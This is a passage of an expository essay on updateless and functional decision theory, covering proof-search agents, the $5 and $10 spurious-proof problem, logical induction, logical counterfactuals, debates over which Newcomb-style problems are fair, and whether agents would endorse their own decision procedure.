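That assumption is hard to justify without circularity. Susan Hurley argued that a theory of rational choice should determine which unit, the individual or the group, ought to act. Gold and Colman doubt that a theory of how to achieve given goals could do this, because someone has to evaluate the options, and the answer may depend on whether that evaluator already has an individual's goals or a group's. They think a justification would have to come from morality instead. David Gauthier holds that rationality itself requires players to seek Pareto-optimal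 outcomes, but Gold and Colman report that he recognises he lacks an argument for this.

The problem is easier for two runs of one algorithm with one utility function, because their builder can choose for both and does not need to persuade either to join a team. Nesov thought this case was too special. He expected a solution to the coordination problem even for two agents with nothing in common.

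The discussion under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* considers one way to extend the builder's role to separate agents. A "cooperative oracle" would give each agent probabilities for what the others will do, chosen so that the agents reach one of the better equilibria. Each agent would then maximise its own expected utility as usual. The post's author had lost enthusiasm for this approach, because the oracle would need "a will of its own" to pull players away from mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and towards a better outcome. The author saw that as imposing a solution from above.

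## Computing the intuition by a general rule

Nesov wanted M to be the output of a single algorithm that works on any world-program, and he wanted that algorithm judged by the same standards in every game.

### What the demand rules out and what it costs

This blocks the adjustment that Nesov called cheating. McAllister's handwritten M wins Dai's game but loses the version with reversed payoffs, so a builder who had to use one algorithm for both games could not choose M. The more games an algorithm has to handle, the harder it is to tune it to any one of them.

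An algorithm can accept every world-program and still contain a hand-picked answer. For example, it could check whether the program is Dai's game, return McAllister's table if so, and do something unrelated otherwise. Excluding this requires the algorithm to reach its probabilities by the same kind of reasoning for every program, which is harder to define than accepting every input.

The builder also gives up the guarantee McAllister had, since he could prove that every M on his shortlist wins Dai's game. Someone who adopts a general algorithm has to work out what it does in each game, and may not like the result. Nobody had such an algorithm in 2010, so the first precise proposals simplified the problem by replacing probabilities with proofs.

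### Searching for proofs

The LessWrong article *ambient decision theory* describes a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic instead of a mathematical intuition. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, sets out a model of this kind that Vladimir Slepnev had proposed. The agent is an algorithm A inside a deterministic world-program U, and it has the source code of both. It reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. For each action a, it looks for a proof of a statement of the form

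if A returns a, then U returns u

where u is a utility. Once it has a proof for every action, it takes the action with the highest u. To stop the search from running forever, the model gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether PA proves a given statement. The model therefore defines a good choice, but nobody could run it.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the world-program U calls the agent's program A once to fill the opaque box and again to pay the agent. PA can prove from this code that U returns 1,000,000 if A returns "one box" and 1,000 if A returns "both boxes", so an agent that finds these two proofs takes one box. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, the corresponding proofs show a payoff of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The builder doesn't have to tell the agent that the two choices are connected, because this follows from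 the code.

Proof search also resolves a problem raised by a LessWrong commenter, whose two world-programs for Newcomb's problem led to different advice although the predictor ran the same code in both. Peano arithmetic can prove that identical code gives identical outputs, so it can prove for both programs that "if the agent returns 'one box', the million is there", and both then lead to the same advice.

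### The $5 and $10 problem

The statements the agent proves are ordinary logical implications, which are true whenever their first part is false. If the agent can prove that it will not take some action, it can also prove that the action would lead to any utility whatsoever. Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that these valid but irrelevant proofs could mislead a UDT agent.

In the standard example, an agent can take $5 or $10, and nothing else matters. PA proves that taking $5 yields 5 and that taking $10 yields 10. But the agent may find a different proof about the $10 first.

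The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Take any statement S. If PA proves "if PA proves S, then S is true", then PA proves S. Suppose the agent tries possible utilities for each action in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It tries 5 first for the $5 and 0 first for the $10, and PA can establish these facts about the search. Then Benson-Tilsen's argument runs as follows:

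1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5.
2. PA then also proves that the agent does not take the $10.
3. PA therefore proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0", because a false statement implies everything.
4. The agent records 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5.
5. The agent takes the $5.

These steps show that if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5. The reasoning is simple enough to carry out within PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent takes the $5. Assuming PA proves only truths, the agent does take it.

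The agent has made no logical mistake, because the implication "if I take the $10, I get 0" is true when it does not take the $10. McAllister's accuracy criterion would not catch the problem, because the agent expects 5 and gets 5. Counterfactual accuracy would catch it, because surgery that made the agent take the $10 would give it 10. The minimal standard that M must not predict a history that contradicts the output under consideration would also catch it. There is no history in which the agent takes the $10 and gets 0, but the agent can use ordinary logic to derive one from a false supposition.

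Benson-Tilsen also worked out what such an agent does under any search order. In this example, it takes the $5 exactly when the first utility it tries for the $10 is lower than both 5 and the first utility it tries for the $5 (assuming that ties favour the $10):

| First utility tried for the $5 | First utility tried for the $10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 5 | $10 |
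| 10 | 10 | $10 |

A builder could therefore steer the agent by reordering a list, even though the order is unrelated to the payoffs. Nesov's demand was supposed to remove this kind of freedom.

Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), gave a related example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. An agent receives a proof from another program, checks it, and takes whichever action the proof shows to be best. The other program searches for a proof that taking $5 is at least as good as not taking it. If it finds one, the agent takes the $5, and the claim becomes true because the agent never takes the alternative. Such a proof exists by Löb's theorem, and the agent accepts it as valid and gets $5 instead of $10.

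cousin_it concluded that a UDT agent cannot use just any mathematical intuition that returns valid arguments, because valid arguments can lead it to any action. Nor does this require a malicious builder. Suppose the branch of the world-program that pays $10 first runs a long calculation. The natural proof that $10 is better has to follow the calculation, but the spurious proof can ignore it and so may be much shorter. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs could then take the $5. If that branch paid 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right action.

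### Taking the action you have proved you will not take

Nesov's repair adds a step before the agent looks for utilities. The agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action, and if it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that action. People call this rule "playing chicken with the universe".

If PA proved that the agent would not take the $10, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false. Assuming that PA proves only truths, no such proof exists, so the agent never has to carry out the threat. This also rules out the spurious proof that taking the $10 yields 0. PA proves that taking the $10 yields 10, so if it also proved that taking the $10 yields 0, it would prove that the agent does not take the $10. The agent therefore finds only the utilities 5 and 10, and takes the $10.

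Nesov's rule mentions no particular game, action or payoff, so it meets his own demand for generality. Benson-Tilsen also proved that something equivalent is unavoidable in his model, which gives further reason to doubt that Nesov added the rule just to get the expected answer. The only search orders that guarantee the best result are those that start, for every action, with a utility at least as high as that of any possible outcome. If the agent could prove that it would not take some action, it would record that very high utility for it. The agent would then take an action it had proved it would not take, so PA would again have proved something false.

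This theorem evaluates search orders by their results without assuming a disputed verdict, because everyone agrees that $10 is better than $5. It provides less support in Newcomb's problem, because Benson-Tilsen's model counts an action as best if agents that take it earn the most, and two-boxers reject that standard. The theorem therefore supports using the rule to prevent spurious proofs, but it doesn't show that proof-based agents are right to take one box.

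Benson-Tilsen still had doubts about the rule. The agent seems to deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities.

Another problem arises when the payoffs depend on what PA can prove. Suppose one envelope contains $5. A second contains $10, unless PA proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it is empty. PA does not prove this, because the agent would respond to such a proof by taking the envelope, so the $10 is there. But the agent takes the $5. By another argument from Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent would take the second envelope only if the chicken rule forced it to, and the rule applies only if that envelope is empty. The chicken rule, introduced as a repair, thus leads the agent to the misleading prediction that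 taking the second envelope would give it nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein use a version that doesn't need a separate rule. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to the outcome being checked. If the agent had proved that it would not take some action, that action would seem to lead to the best outcome, so the agent would choose it. This protects the agent's own choices, but the method can fail when someone uses it to work out what another program should have done. For example, a program might always return Low in a world where High yields 3, Medium yields 2 and Low yields 1. PA proves that the program does not return Medium, so it also proves that returning Medium would yield 3. If the method checks Medium before High, it returns Medium as the best choice.

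The result can be unwelcome even when every proof is sound. In another game that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human writes 9, reasoning that the agent is a powerful predictor. The agent predicts this and writes 1, the best reply. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that a better predictor does worse. A builder who accepts Nesov's demand cannot fix this by changing M for this game alone.

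### Proofs about single outputs and about maps

Proof search also clarifies how UDT1 differs from UDT1.1. In a 2018 discussion under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, the post's author and a commenter disagreed about which games need UDT1.1. The author thought that UDT1 could handle the matching-button game, in which both players get $200 for pressing 2 and $100 for pressing 1, but that only UDT1.1 could handle the game in which an experimenter tells each player which button to press.

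Suppose the experimenter tells Alice to press 1 and Bob to press 2. A proof-based UDT1 agent in Alice's position looks for a utility that follows if every run told to press 1 does so. There is no easy proof of one, because the payoff also depends on Bob, who has received a different instruction. UDT1.1 looks for the utility of each map from instructions to buttons, and the rules determine it:

| Map | Alice, told 1, presses | Bob, told 2, presses | Each player gets |
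|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 1 | 2 | $500 |
| Disobey | 2 | 1 | $0 |
| Always press 1 | 1 | 1 | $100 |
| Always press 2 | 2 | 2 | $100 |

The agent picks the first map, and both players follow it. In the matching-button game, the players receive the same input, so UDT1 can already prove that pressing 2 gives each player $200.

The commenter did not see why the instruction game needed UDT1.1, since obeying looks better unless it makes the other player less likely to obey. The two were thinking of different agents. The commenter had in mind a UDT1 agent that uses probabilities. If p is the probability that the other player obeys when this player obeys, and q is the probability that the other obeys when this player does not, then

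EU(obey) = 500p + 100(1 − p) = 100 + 400p

EU(disobey) = 100q

Obeying is better for every p and q, except for a tie when p = 0 and q = 1, so almost any M wins this game.

In the matching-button game, the positions are reversed. Suppose M gives probability r to the other player pressing 1, regardless of what the agent does. Button 1 is then worth 100r and button 2 is worth 200(1 − r), so the agent presses button 1, the worse button, whenever r is above two-thirds. It can avoid this if M makes the two choices match, but the commenter pointed out that this assumes a correlation without any mechanism that would lead an agent to believe in it.

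Each kind of UDT1 agent is therefore reliable in the game where the other has difficulty. The author replied that we cannot know what an intuition-based agent would do in general until someone formalises mathematical intuition. Proof search does not support Nesov's hope that UDT1 could solve Dai's game, because run 2 receives a different input and run 1 therefore has no easy proof of what follows from returning A. UDT1.1 can read the value of all four maps from the world-program.

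### Probabilities for mathematical statements

A general M also has to handle statements that the agent has not yet proved or disproved, and ordinary probability theory is not enough for this. Suppose a certain digit of π is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and a statement must be at least as probable as any statement it follows from. Anyone who obeys the laws of probability must therefore be as sure of the digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2, even if they have never calculated it.

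Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a standard for reasoners with limited time to think. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a reasoner that gives the statement a probability of 50 percent will buy or sell shares at 50 cents. Each day the reasoner may change its prices, while a slow theorem-prover adds to a list of proved statements. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from the reasoner while risking only a limited loss. ("Efficient" means that the time needed to compute each day's trades grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of days.)

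"Logical Induction" proves that a computable algorithm can meet this criterion, and that many other desirable properties follow. One is that the price of every statement eventually settles. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high. The reasoner also learns to assign a probability of about 10 percent to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, if it has no quick way to calculate the digit. If two statements about a program's output cannot both be true, it learns to give them probabilities that add up to no more than about 1, even before it can run the program.

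In a shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that a good reasoner should have. They designed their criterion to secure only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and found that the other ten follow. The criterion is a much better example of what Nesov wanted than McAllister's list, because it applies to every statement in the language and the ten properties that its designers did not build in give it independent support.

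One of the twelve properties is that a reasoner should not hold extreme beliefs about mathematics without a proof, which matches Nesov's objection to certainty. The theorem for this property, however, concerns the prices that the reasoner approaches in the long run, and covers only statements that the theorem-prover never proves or disproves. It does not cover statements about what a terminating algorithm returns on a given input, because the theorem-prover eventually proves or disproves those.

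Garrabrant and colleagues also say that their algorithm is impractical and is not a decision procedure. It uses resources inefficiently. Most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, but a UDT agent has to choose at a particular moment.

### Outputs that never occur

Logical induction has a more basic limitation as a source for M. UDT compares all the outputs an algorithm might return, but the algorithm returns only one on a given input. The logical induction criterion penalizes only prices that traders can exploit, and traders profit only from what turns out to be true or false, so they can't profit from wrong estimates of what the other outputs would have led to.

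Suppose an algorithm will return B. Before this is known, the reasoner prices a share in "it returns A" at 0.1 cents and a share in "it returns A and earns nothing" at 0.09 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives a 90 percent chance that the algorithm earns nothing if it returns A. When it returns B, both shares become worthless, so both prices were nearly correct. A trader who thought the chance should have been 10 percent can bet on this directly only with a wager that is void if the algorithm returns B. The result therefore does not correct the 90 percent estimate, although that estimate may be why the algorithm avoided A.

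Using implications instead of conditional probabilities does not help. Once the algorithm has returned B, "if it returns A, it earns u" is true for every u, so a good reasoner should price all these statements near $1. This is the $5 and $10 problem restated in terms of probabilities. Benson-Tilsen likewise observed that the problem of spurious proofs becomes the problem of conditioning on something with probability zero.

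A builder could make every output possible by giving the agent a small chance of acting at random. The conditional probabilities are then defined, but they may be the wrong ones for evaluating an action. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays disrupt its hardware. Given that it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged, and it would pay a large sum to have itself reset. The evidential formula can therefore rate the best action as bad because hardware damage usually accompanies it.

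The agent needs a *logical counterfactual*, a statement about what would follow if an algorithm returned something it does not actually return. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of such obstacles, attributes the difficulty to the agent being part of the world it acts on. Traditional models treat the agent as separate from its environment and give it a known function from actions to outcomes, but an agent that is part of a larger program is not given one.

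Schwarz gives several reasons to doubt that a good account is available. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he notes that mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions when they prove something by contradiction. They suppose that there is a largest prime, for instance, and accept everything that follows, including the contradiction. An agent that reasoned this way about an output its algorithm does not return could conclude that the opaque box was both full and empty. If it refused to draw some of these conclusions, its beliefs would violate the ordinary laws of probability, which require an agent that is certain of something to be certain of whatever logically follows from it.

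He also asks how much else should change when an agent supposes a different output. Say a theory recommends B in one decision problem and B′ in a second. When an agent supposes that the theory recommended A in the first problem, may it still assume that the theory recommends B′ in the second? If not, the theory could recommend an action because of the benefits of a different action in a different problem. A defender of logical counterfactuals needs a rule for what to hold fixed, and UDT does not include one.

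### Near-copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The choice of rule can change what an agent does even in a familiar case. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* considers real agents, which could only approximate an ideal version of UDT or functional decision theory. Two such agents would probably use different shortcuts, so they would not be running the same algorithm. The post compares two ways for one agent to predict the other's choice.

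In the version with logical counterfactuals, the agent supposes a change in the output of its own approximation. The other agent's approximation is a different algorithm, and its output does not depend on this one, so the agent treats it as fixed and defects, as a causal reasoner would. In the version with conditional probability, the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. If m is the probability that the choices match, then with the payoffs used by Soares and Fallenstein

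EU(cooperate) = 2m

EU(defect) = m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m

and cooperation is better if m is above three-quarters.

The post assumes that each agent follows the ideal theory's recommendation with some probability, and that their errors are independent. If that probability is a for both, and each starts with even odds on what the ideal theory recommends, then m = a² + (1 − a)², which exceeds three-quarters when a is above about 0.85. Agents that approximate the ideal theory fairly well would therefore cooperate under conditional probability, whereas under logical counterfactuals even a slight difference between their algorithms can lead to defection.

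The post considers several replies. The agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple cases and approximate it only in hard ones, but they would then have to draw the line between simple and hard cases in exactly the same place. They might reason that both approximations derive from one ideal theory, and act as though changing their own output partly changed the other's. But this influence may not exist, and the agents may only be pretending that it does. Conditional probability does not guarantee cooperation either, because the agents' choices might be only weakly correlated if they developed from different starting principles.

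This is a real difficulty for logical counterfactuals that depend on exact identity. McAllister's criteria similarly give different results when two copies read different clocks. But the post favours conditional probability because it leads near-copies to cooperate, and a causal theorist who thinks the agents should defect will see no advantage in this. Judging a general rule by a disputed case does not supply the independent reason for M that Nesov wanted.

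### Recent work

Philosophers still disagree about how to interpret counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose "if" clause is impossible. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) belongs to a literature that includes Daniel Nolan's 1997 work on impossible worlds and a 2022 paper on "classical counterpossibles" by Rohan French, Patrick Girard and David Ripley.

Another approach makes the choice of counterfactuals an explicit part of the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents that are part of the environment they predict. The usual equilibrium test holds the other players' policies fixed, which can be inaccurate if the policies are functionally related. The paper instead defines an *embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best response under a method of evaluating counterfactuals that all the agents have agreed on. Mutual cooperation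 in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma can then be an equilibrium. The definition allows for the dependence that UDT was meant to capture, but the agents have to agree on the method before anyone can say which policies are in equilibrium.

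## Judging whole theories by performance, self-endorsement and axioms

The criteria so far apply to M, or to the counterfactuals M relies on. A theorist can instead judge a complete decision theory by how well its followers do, by whether they would keep it if they could change it, or by whether it satisfies general axioms. None of these standards specifies an action, but each can favour one theory from the start.

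### Two ways to score Newcomb's problem

Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers play Newcomb's problem against a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time. We would expect these results:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 players get $1,000,000 | 10 players get nothing | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 players get $1,001,000 | 990 players get $1,000 | $11,000 |

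On average, the one-boxers do far better. But among players whose opaque boxes had the same contents, the two-boxers are always $1,000 ahead.

Nobody disputes these numbers. The averages are the values that the evidential formula gives the two options. Comparing players with the same box contents holds the prediction fixed, as the causal formula does. A theorist therefore has to choose between the formulas before deciding which players performed better. Caspar Oesterheld has objected on these grounds to choosing a decision theory by how much its followers win.

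Schwarz makes a similar complaint about functional decision theory (FDT). Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed FDT, argue that it outperforms its rivals. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and FDT recommends refusing. Among people who are blackmailed, those who pay do much better than those who refuse, but people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed.

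Which policy is better depends on how often each type of person is blackmailed. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer approaches only people it expects to pay but misjudges a fraction e of people. Someone who would refuse loses 1,000,000 × e dollars on average, and someone who would pay loses 1 − e dollars. Refusing is better only if the blackmailer misjudges fewer than about one person in a million.

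One reader replied to Schwarz that if the blackmailer never makes mistakes, nobody who would refuse can ever be in the situation where refusing leaves them worse off. Schwarz answered that he had meant a fallible blackmailer. He accepted that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he preferred to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. Causal decision theory generally does better on that measure. He admitted that he could not prove his measure was better.

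William MacAskill made the same point with a case called Bomb. An agent sees a bomb in one of two boxes and can pay $100 to take the other. A predictor that almost never errs placed the bomb because it expected the agent to pay. FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb, since agents disposed to do so almost never find one there. MacAskill holds that an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the one with the best result. Anyone who accepts this seemingly innocuous principle has already rejected updateless reasoning, because the principle also implies that the agent in Dai's coin-toss example should keep its $100 after the coin lands heads.

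Schwarz points out another problem with crediting an agent's success to its decision theory. An engineer could get much of the same benefit by changing what the agent values. For example, a vengeful causal agent refuses blackmail, and one that cares about its clone cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Which problems are fair

Anyone who uses performance as a test has to exclude some problems. If a demon kills everyone who follows causal decision theory, they do badly through no fault in their reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that, in "fair" problems, FDT always does at least as well as the causal and evidential theories. According to Schwarz, they count a dilemma as fair if the agent has accurate beliefs and the result depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that dilemma.

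Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If it means evidential dependence, evidential decision theory will often do better than FDT. If it means causal dependence, a causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent does not control. Schwarz grants that on one reading FDT does best in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

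He also describes a person who knows that having children would make her miserable. She believes that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that she have children, and people in her position who follow it lead much worse lives than those who follow causal decision theory. A defender could call this problem unfair because the result also depends on her father's behaviour. But the result in Newcomb's problem also depends on the predictor's behaviour, so the defender needs a reason to treat the two differently.

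Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, defines fairness more narrowly, excluding only problems whose rewards refer to the decision theory an agent uses. This rules out the demon's problem but allows Newcomb's problem, because the predictor rewards agents it expects to take one box, however they reason. Greene uses this to answer the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality. A predictor that did so would have to look for irrationality itself, which would make the problem very different.

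This definition does not rely on a disputed kind of dependence. But it only settles whether Newcomb's problem belongs in the test, not how to score it.

### Testing acts or testing theories

Greene treats the scoring as a question of experimental design. A pharmacologist varies the medication and measures its effect on the disease. A decision theorist can do the same in a thought experiment by writing down what the agent believes, imagining a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, and working out the average result for each treatment. The treatment could be an act or a decision theory.

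We test acts by holding fixed everything they do not cause. In Newcomb's problem, that includes the prediction, so taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. We test decision theories by starting the experiment earlier, when the agent could still adopt one theory or another. The predictor then responds to the theory, and agents whose theory recommends one box tend to get the million. Greene thinks the disagreement over Newcomb's problem is about which of these experiments to run.

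The table compares the results with those of a third experiment, which suits evidential theorists because it holds fixed only what the act gives no evidence about. When the boxes are transparent, the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. In the smoking lesion, a medical condition causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless.

| What the experiment compares | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Smoking lesion |
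|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, causal version | both boxes | both boxes | smoke |
| Acts, evidential version | one box | both boxes | disputed |
| Decision theories | one box | one box | smoke |

Causal and evidential agents both tend to end up poor when the boxes are transparent, so Greene concludes that the evidential theory's success in Newcomb's problem does not generalise. He calls a theory "success-first" if it is meant to do well in both versions. Such a theory should still recommend smoking, because neither the choice nor the theory behind it affects who has the condition.

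Greene tests theories by their performance because he thinks rationality should not be a hindrance. Once we remove differences in ability, belief and luck, we might expect the most rational agents to do best. A causal theorist can answer that rational agents sometimes do worse because someone has already decided to reward others. Greene thinks people who judge rationality by acts should accept this. His own justification depends on the claim that decision theories are "the proper independent variable", which a causal theorist denies. His framework therefore makes the disputed premise clear but does not provide a neutral argument for it.

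The approach is more persuasive in coordination problems, where Greene follows the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Choosing at random wins half the time, but a large majority of people say "heads" and so win much more often. Schelling thought players need some rule to beat chance, and that the most successful rule is rational whatever the reasoning behind it. His view would also justify an arbitrary tie-breaker in Dai's game, since both causal and evidential theorists want the runs to return different letters.

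A success-first theorist still has to decide when the experiment starts. Greene reviews three earlier proposals that founder on this:

- David Gauthier's agent follows the plan that would have been best at some earlier time, but Gauthier does not specify which. It takes one box if that time is before the prediction and both boxes if it is after.
- Edward McClennen's agent keeps resolutions that it actually made. If nobody warned it about the predictor, it made no resolution and takes both boxes.
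- Christopher Meacham's agent follows the strategy it would have chosen from its initial beliefs, before it had any evidence. On a causal reading, with a nearly perfect predictor, that strategy takes one box only if the agent gives a probability above 0.001 to the prediction still being in the future. Greene doubts that an agent with no evidence could have a definite probability for this.

Greene's own test starts at the moment when the agent can adopt a theory. If the predictor acted before the agent was born, he says, we are testing whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's theory. His test therefore does not support taking one box in that case, although UDT and FDT may recommend it. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable problem. If he is right, a theory's ranking depends on which problems the theorist includes.

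Other definitions of winning avoid the dispute over Newcomb's problem but give little guidance. Everyone can agree that an agent should not follow a strategy when it is certain that another is better, but very different procedures meet that standard, including some that don't use precise probabilities. An agent that relies on what has worked before needs beliefs about whether the causes of past success still operate, and past success cannot justify all of those beliefs without a regress. Some learning methods provably approach the best possible results, but they need many attempts and feedback on each, which an agent facing a single irreversible choice does not have.

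In a LessWrong discussion of these limits, one participant objected that nobody believes avoiding such strategies is enough to determine what an agent should do. Another defended winning as a guide to Newcomb's problem, arguing that a choice can affect whether the agent's situation ever arises, which an ordinary payoff table leaves out. This is a reason to count a choice's effects on which problems an agent faces, but Schwarz's preferred measure ignores those effects, so the defence will not persuade him.

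### Agents that would keep their own procedure

We could instead test a theory against its own standards, without an outside measure of success. An agent that can rewrite its own code endorses its decision procedure if, reasoning by that procedure, it sees no gain in switching to another.

Causal decision theory fails the test of self-endorsement. Suppose a causal agent learns on Monday that a predictor will scan its code on Tuesday and offer it Newcomb's boxes on Wednesday. Rewriting itself on Monday to take one box would cause a favourable prediction and, if the predictor is 99 percent accurate, raise its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so the agent would do it. If the scan had taken place on Sunday, the same rewrite would cost the agent $1,000, so it would not do it. A causal agent would therefore become one that takes account of predictions based on its new code but treats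 earlier predictions as fixed.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that even this improved agent can do badly. In their example, a researcher has a copy of an AI system's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the system will pay. The system may rewrite itself before the researcher decides, but the researcher's prediction takes this into account. Since a rewrite cannot causally affect the prediction, a causal agent sees no benefit in becoming one that refuses. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, and the system pays.

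A causal theorist can accept all of this. Philosophers have long recognised that a rational person may have good reason to become irrational, for example to deter a blackmailer. Brian Hedden goes further and denies that rationality requires a person's choices at different times to fit together. On his view, Monday's agent and Wednesday's agent are separate decision-makers, and Wednesday's agent has no duty to carry out Monday's plan.

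UDT does better on this test. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that versions of UDT endorse themselves under certain assumptions. An agent *trusts* its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self. A set of properties *tiles* if earlier versions of the agent trust later ones, so that the properties persist.

In their model, every action that modifies the agent has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot that could solder its own circuits could also pretend to solder them. So for any map from inputs to outputs that includes self-modification, another map produces the same outward behaviour without it.

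The main assumption, fairness, is that the utility the agent expects from a map depends only on the outward behaviour the map produces. A fair environment may punish agents for walking east, but not for using a particular programming language. Demski and colleagues argue that some such assumption is unavoidable, because otherwise the environment could punish agents for keeping their procedure.

A UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for every self-modifying map it considers, another map behaves identically without any modification and has the same value.

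Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because UDT1.1 chooses its whole map in one calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust. A realistic agent has to do some of its thinking later, so they want a result in which the agent trusts its later self without knowing exactly what that self will do. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this requirement the Vingean Principle.

UDT1 is more realistic in this respect, but a UDT1 agent can settle on a worse outcome in coordination problems. In the matching-button game, for example, it presses the worse button if it expects its other run to do so. Such an agent would have a reason to turn itself into a UDT1.1 agent.

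A second theorem excludes these cases by assuming that whenever a map is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its outputs also looks at least as good. UDT1 then has no reason to modify itself. But Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to supposing that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

Their third theorem gives the agent more reasoning to do. Each self-modification may change only one response and may not trigger other self-modifications. The agent knows that it follows UDT1 but not which outputs it will return, and it is certain that its best response to one observation will fit with its best response to another. It must also value a future best choice at least as highly as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know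 the move, and they consider it a serious weakness. The proof also requires the agent to have probabilities about its own probabilities, which is hard to arrange without contradiction.

### What self-endorsement leaves open

The theorem for UDT1.1 does not help a builder choose M. Suppose M gives the million the same probability whichever map the agent implements, and whether or not it rewrites itself. The agent then takes both boxes and calculates that it would lose $1,000 by rewriting itself to take only one. Its expectations satisfy the fairness assumption, so the theorem applies and the agent endorses itself. If M instead makes the million much more likely when the agent's map takes one box, the agent takes one box and endorses itself too. Even an agent that chose the map with the lowest expected utility would keep its procedure, because no rewrite could lower its expected utility further.

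The conditions also suit updateless theories from the start. The model evaluates every action from one fixed set of beliefs, and Demski and colleagues deliberately leave out causal notions to stay close to the spirit of UDT. Causal decision theory fails because its evaluation of one-boxing changes between Monday and Wednesday, so anyone who requires the evaluation to stay the same has already decided against the theory.

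Still, this objection is only a partial defense of causal decision theory. On Monday, the agent rejects its procedure using its own causal calculation, not a standard taken from the theory's opponents. A builder who wants an agent to keep using its original procedure therefore has a practical reason not to choose the causal one. That reason does not settle whether one-boxing is rational on Wednesday.

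The conflict between causal reasoning and the best advance plan also depends on what the agent believes about its own position. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, note that an agent in Newcomb's problem might be in a simulation the predictor is running to make its forecast. If so, taking one box would cause the predictor to fill the real box. Suppose the agent wants the real player to get as much as possible and assigns probability s to being in an accurate simulation. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 with probability s and costs $1,000 with probability 1 − s, so the causal formula favours taking one box whenever s is above 1/1,001.

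Cooper and colleagues look for reasonable beliefs that would make causal recommendations match the best advance plan in other problems as well. The beliefs must be reasonable because a theorist who set s above 1/1,001 only to get the agent to take one box would be doing what Nesov called cheating.

### Decision rules as voting rules

A theorist can also state axioms that any acceptable theory must satisfy, instead of testing what happens to a theory's followers. Schwarz points out that standard decision theories already have this kind of support. *Representation theorems*, for example, derive the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler constraints on preferences. Schwarz wants to know which of the constraints behind causal decision theory Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

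Axioms can also conflict. The philosopher R. A. Briggs proved in 2010 that no decision theory can meet two reasonable-looking conditions at once. The central idea, quoted in the LessWrong post *‘Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes’*, is to treat a decision rule as a voting rule whose voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each option it might choose.

Each future self has the beliefs that its own choice supports. It rates every option by the causal formula, using those beliefs. In the notation of *Tournament Decision Theory*, which generalises Briggs's approach, the rating that the self who chose X gives to option Y is

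V_X(Y) = Σ P(S | X) × U(Y and S), summed over the states S

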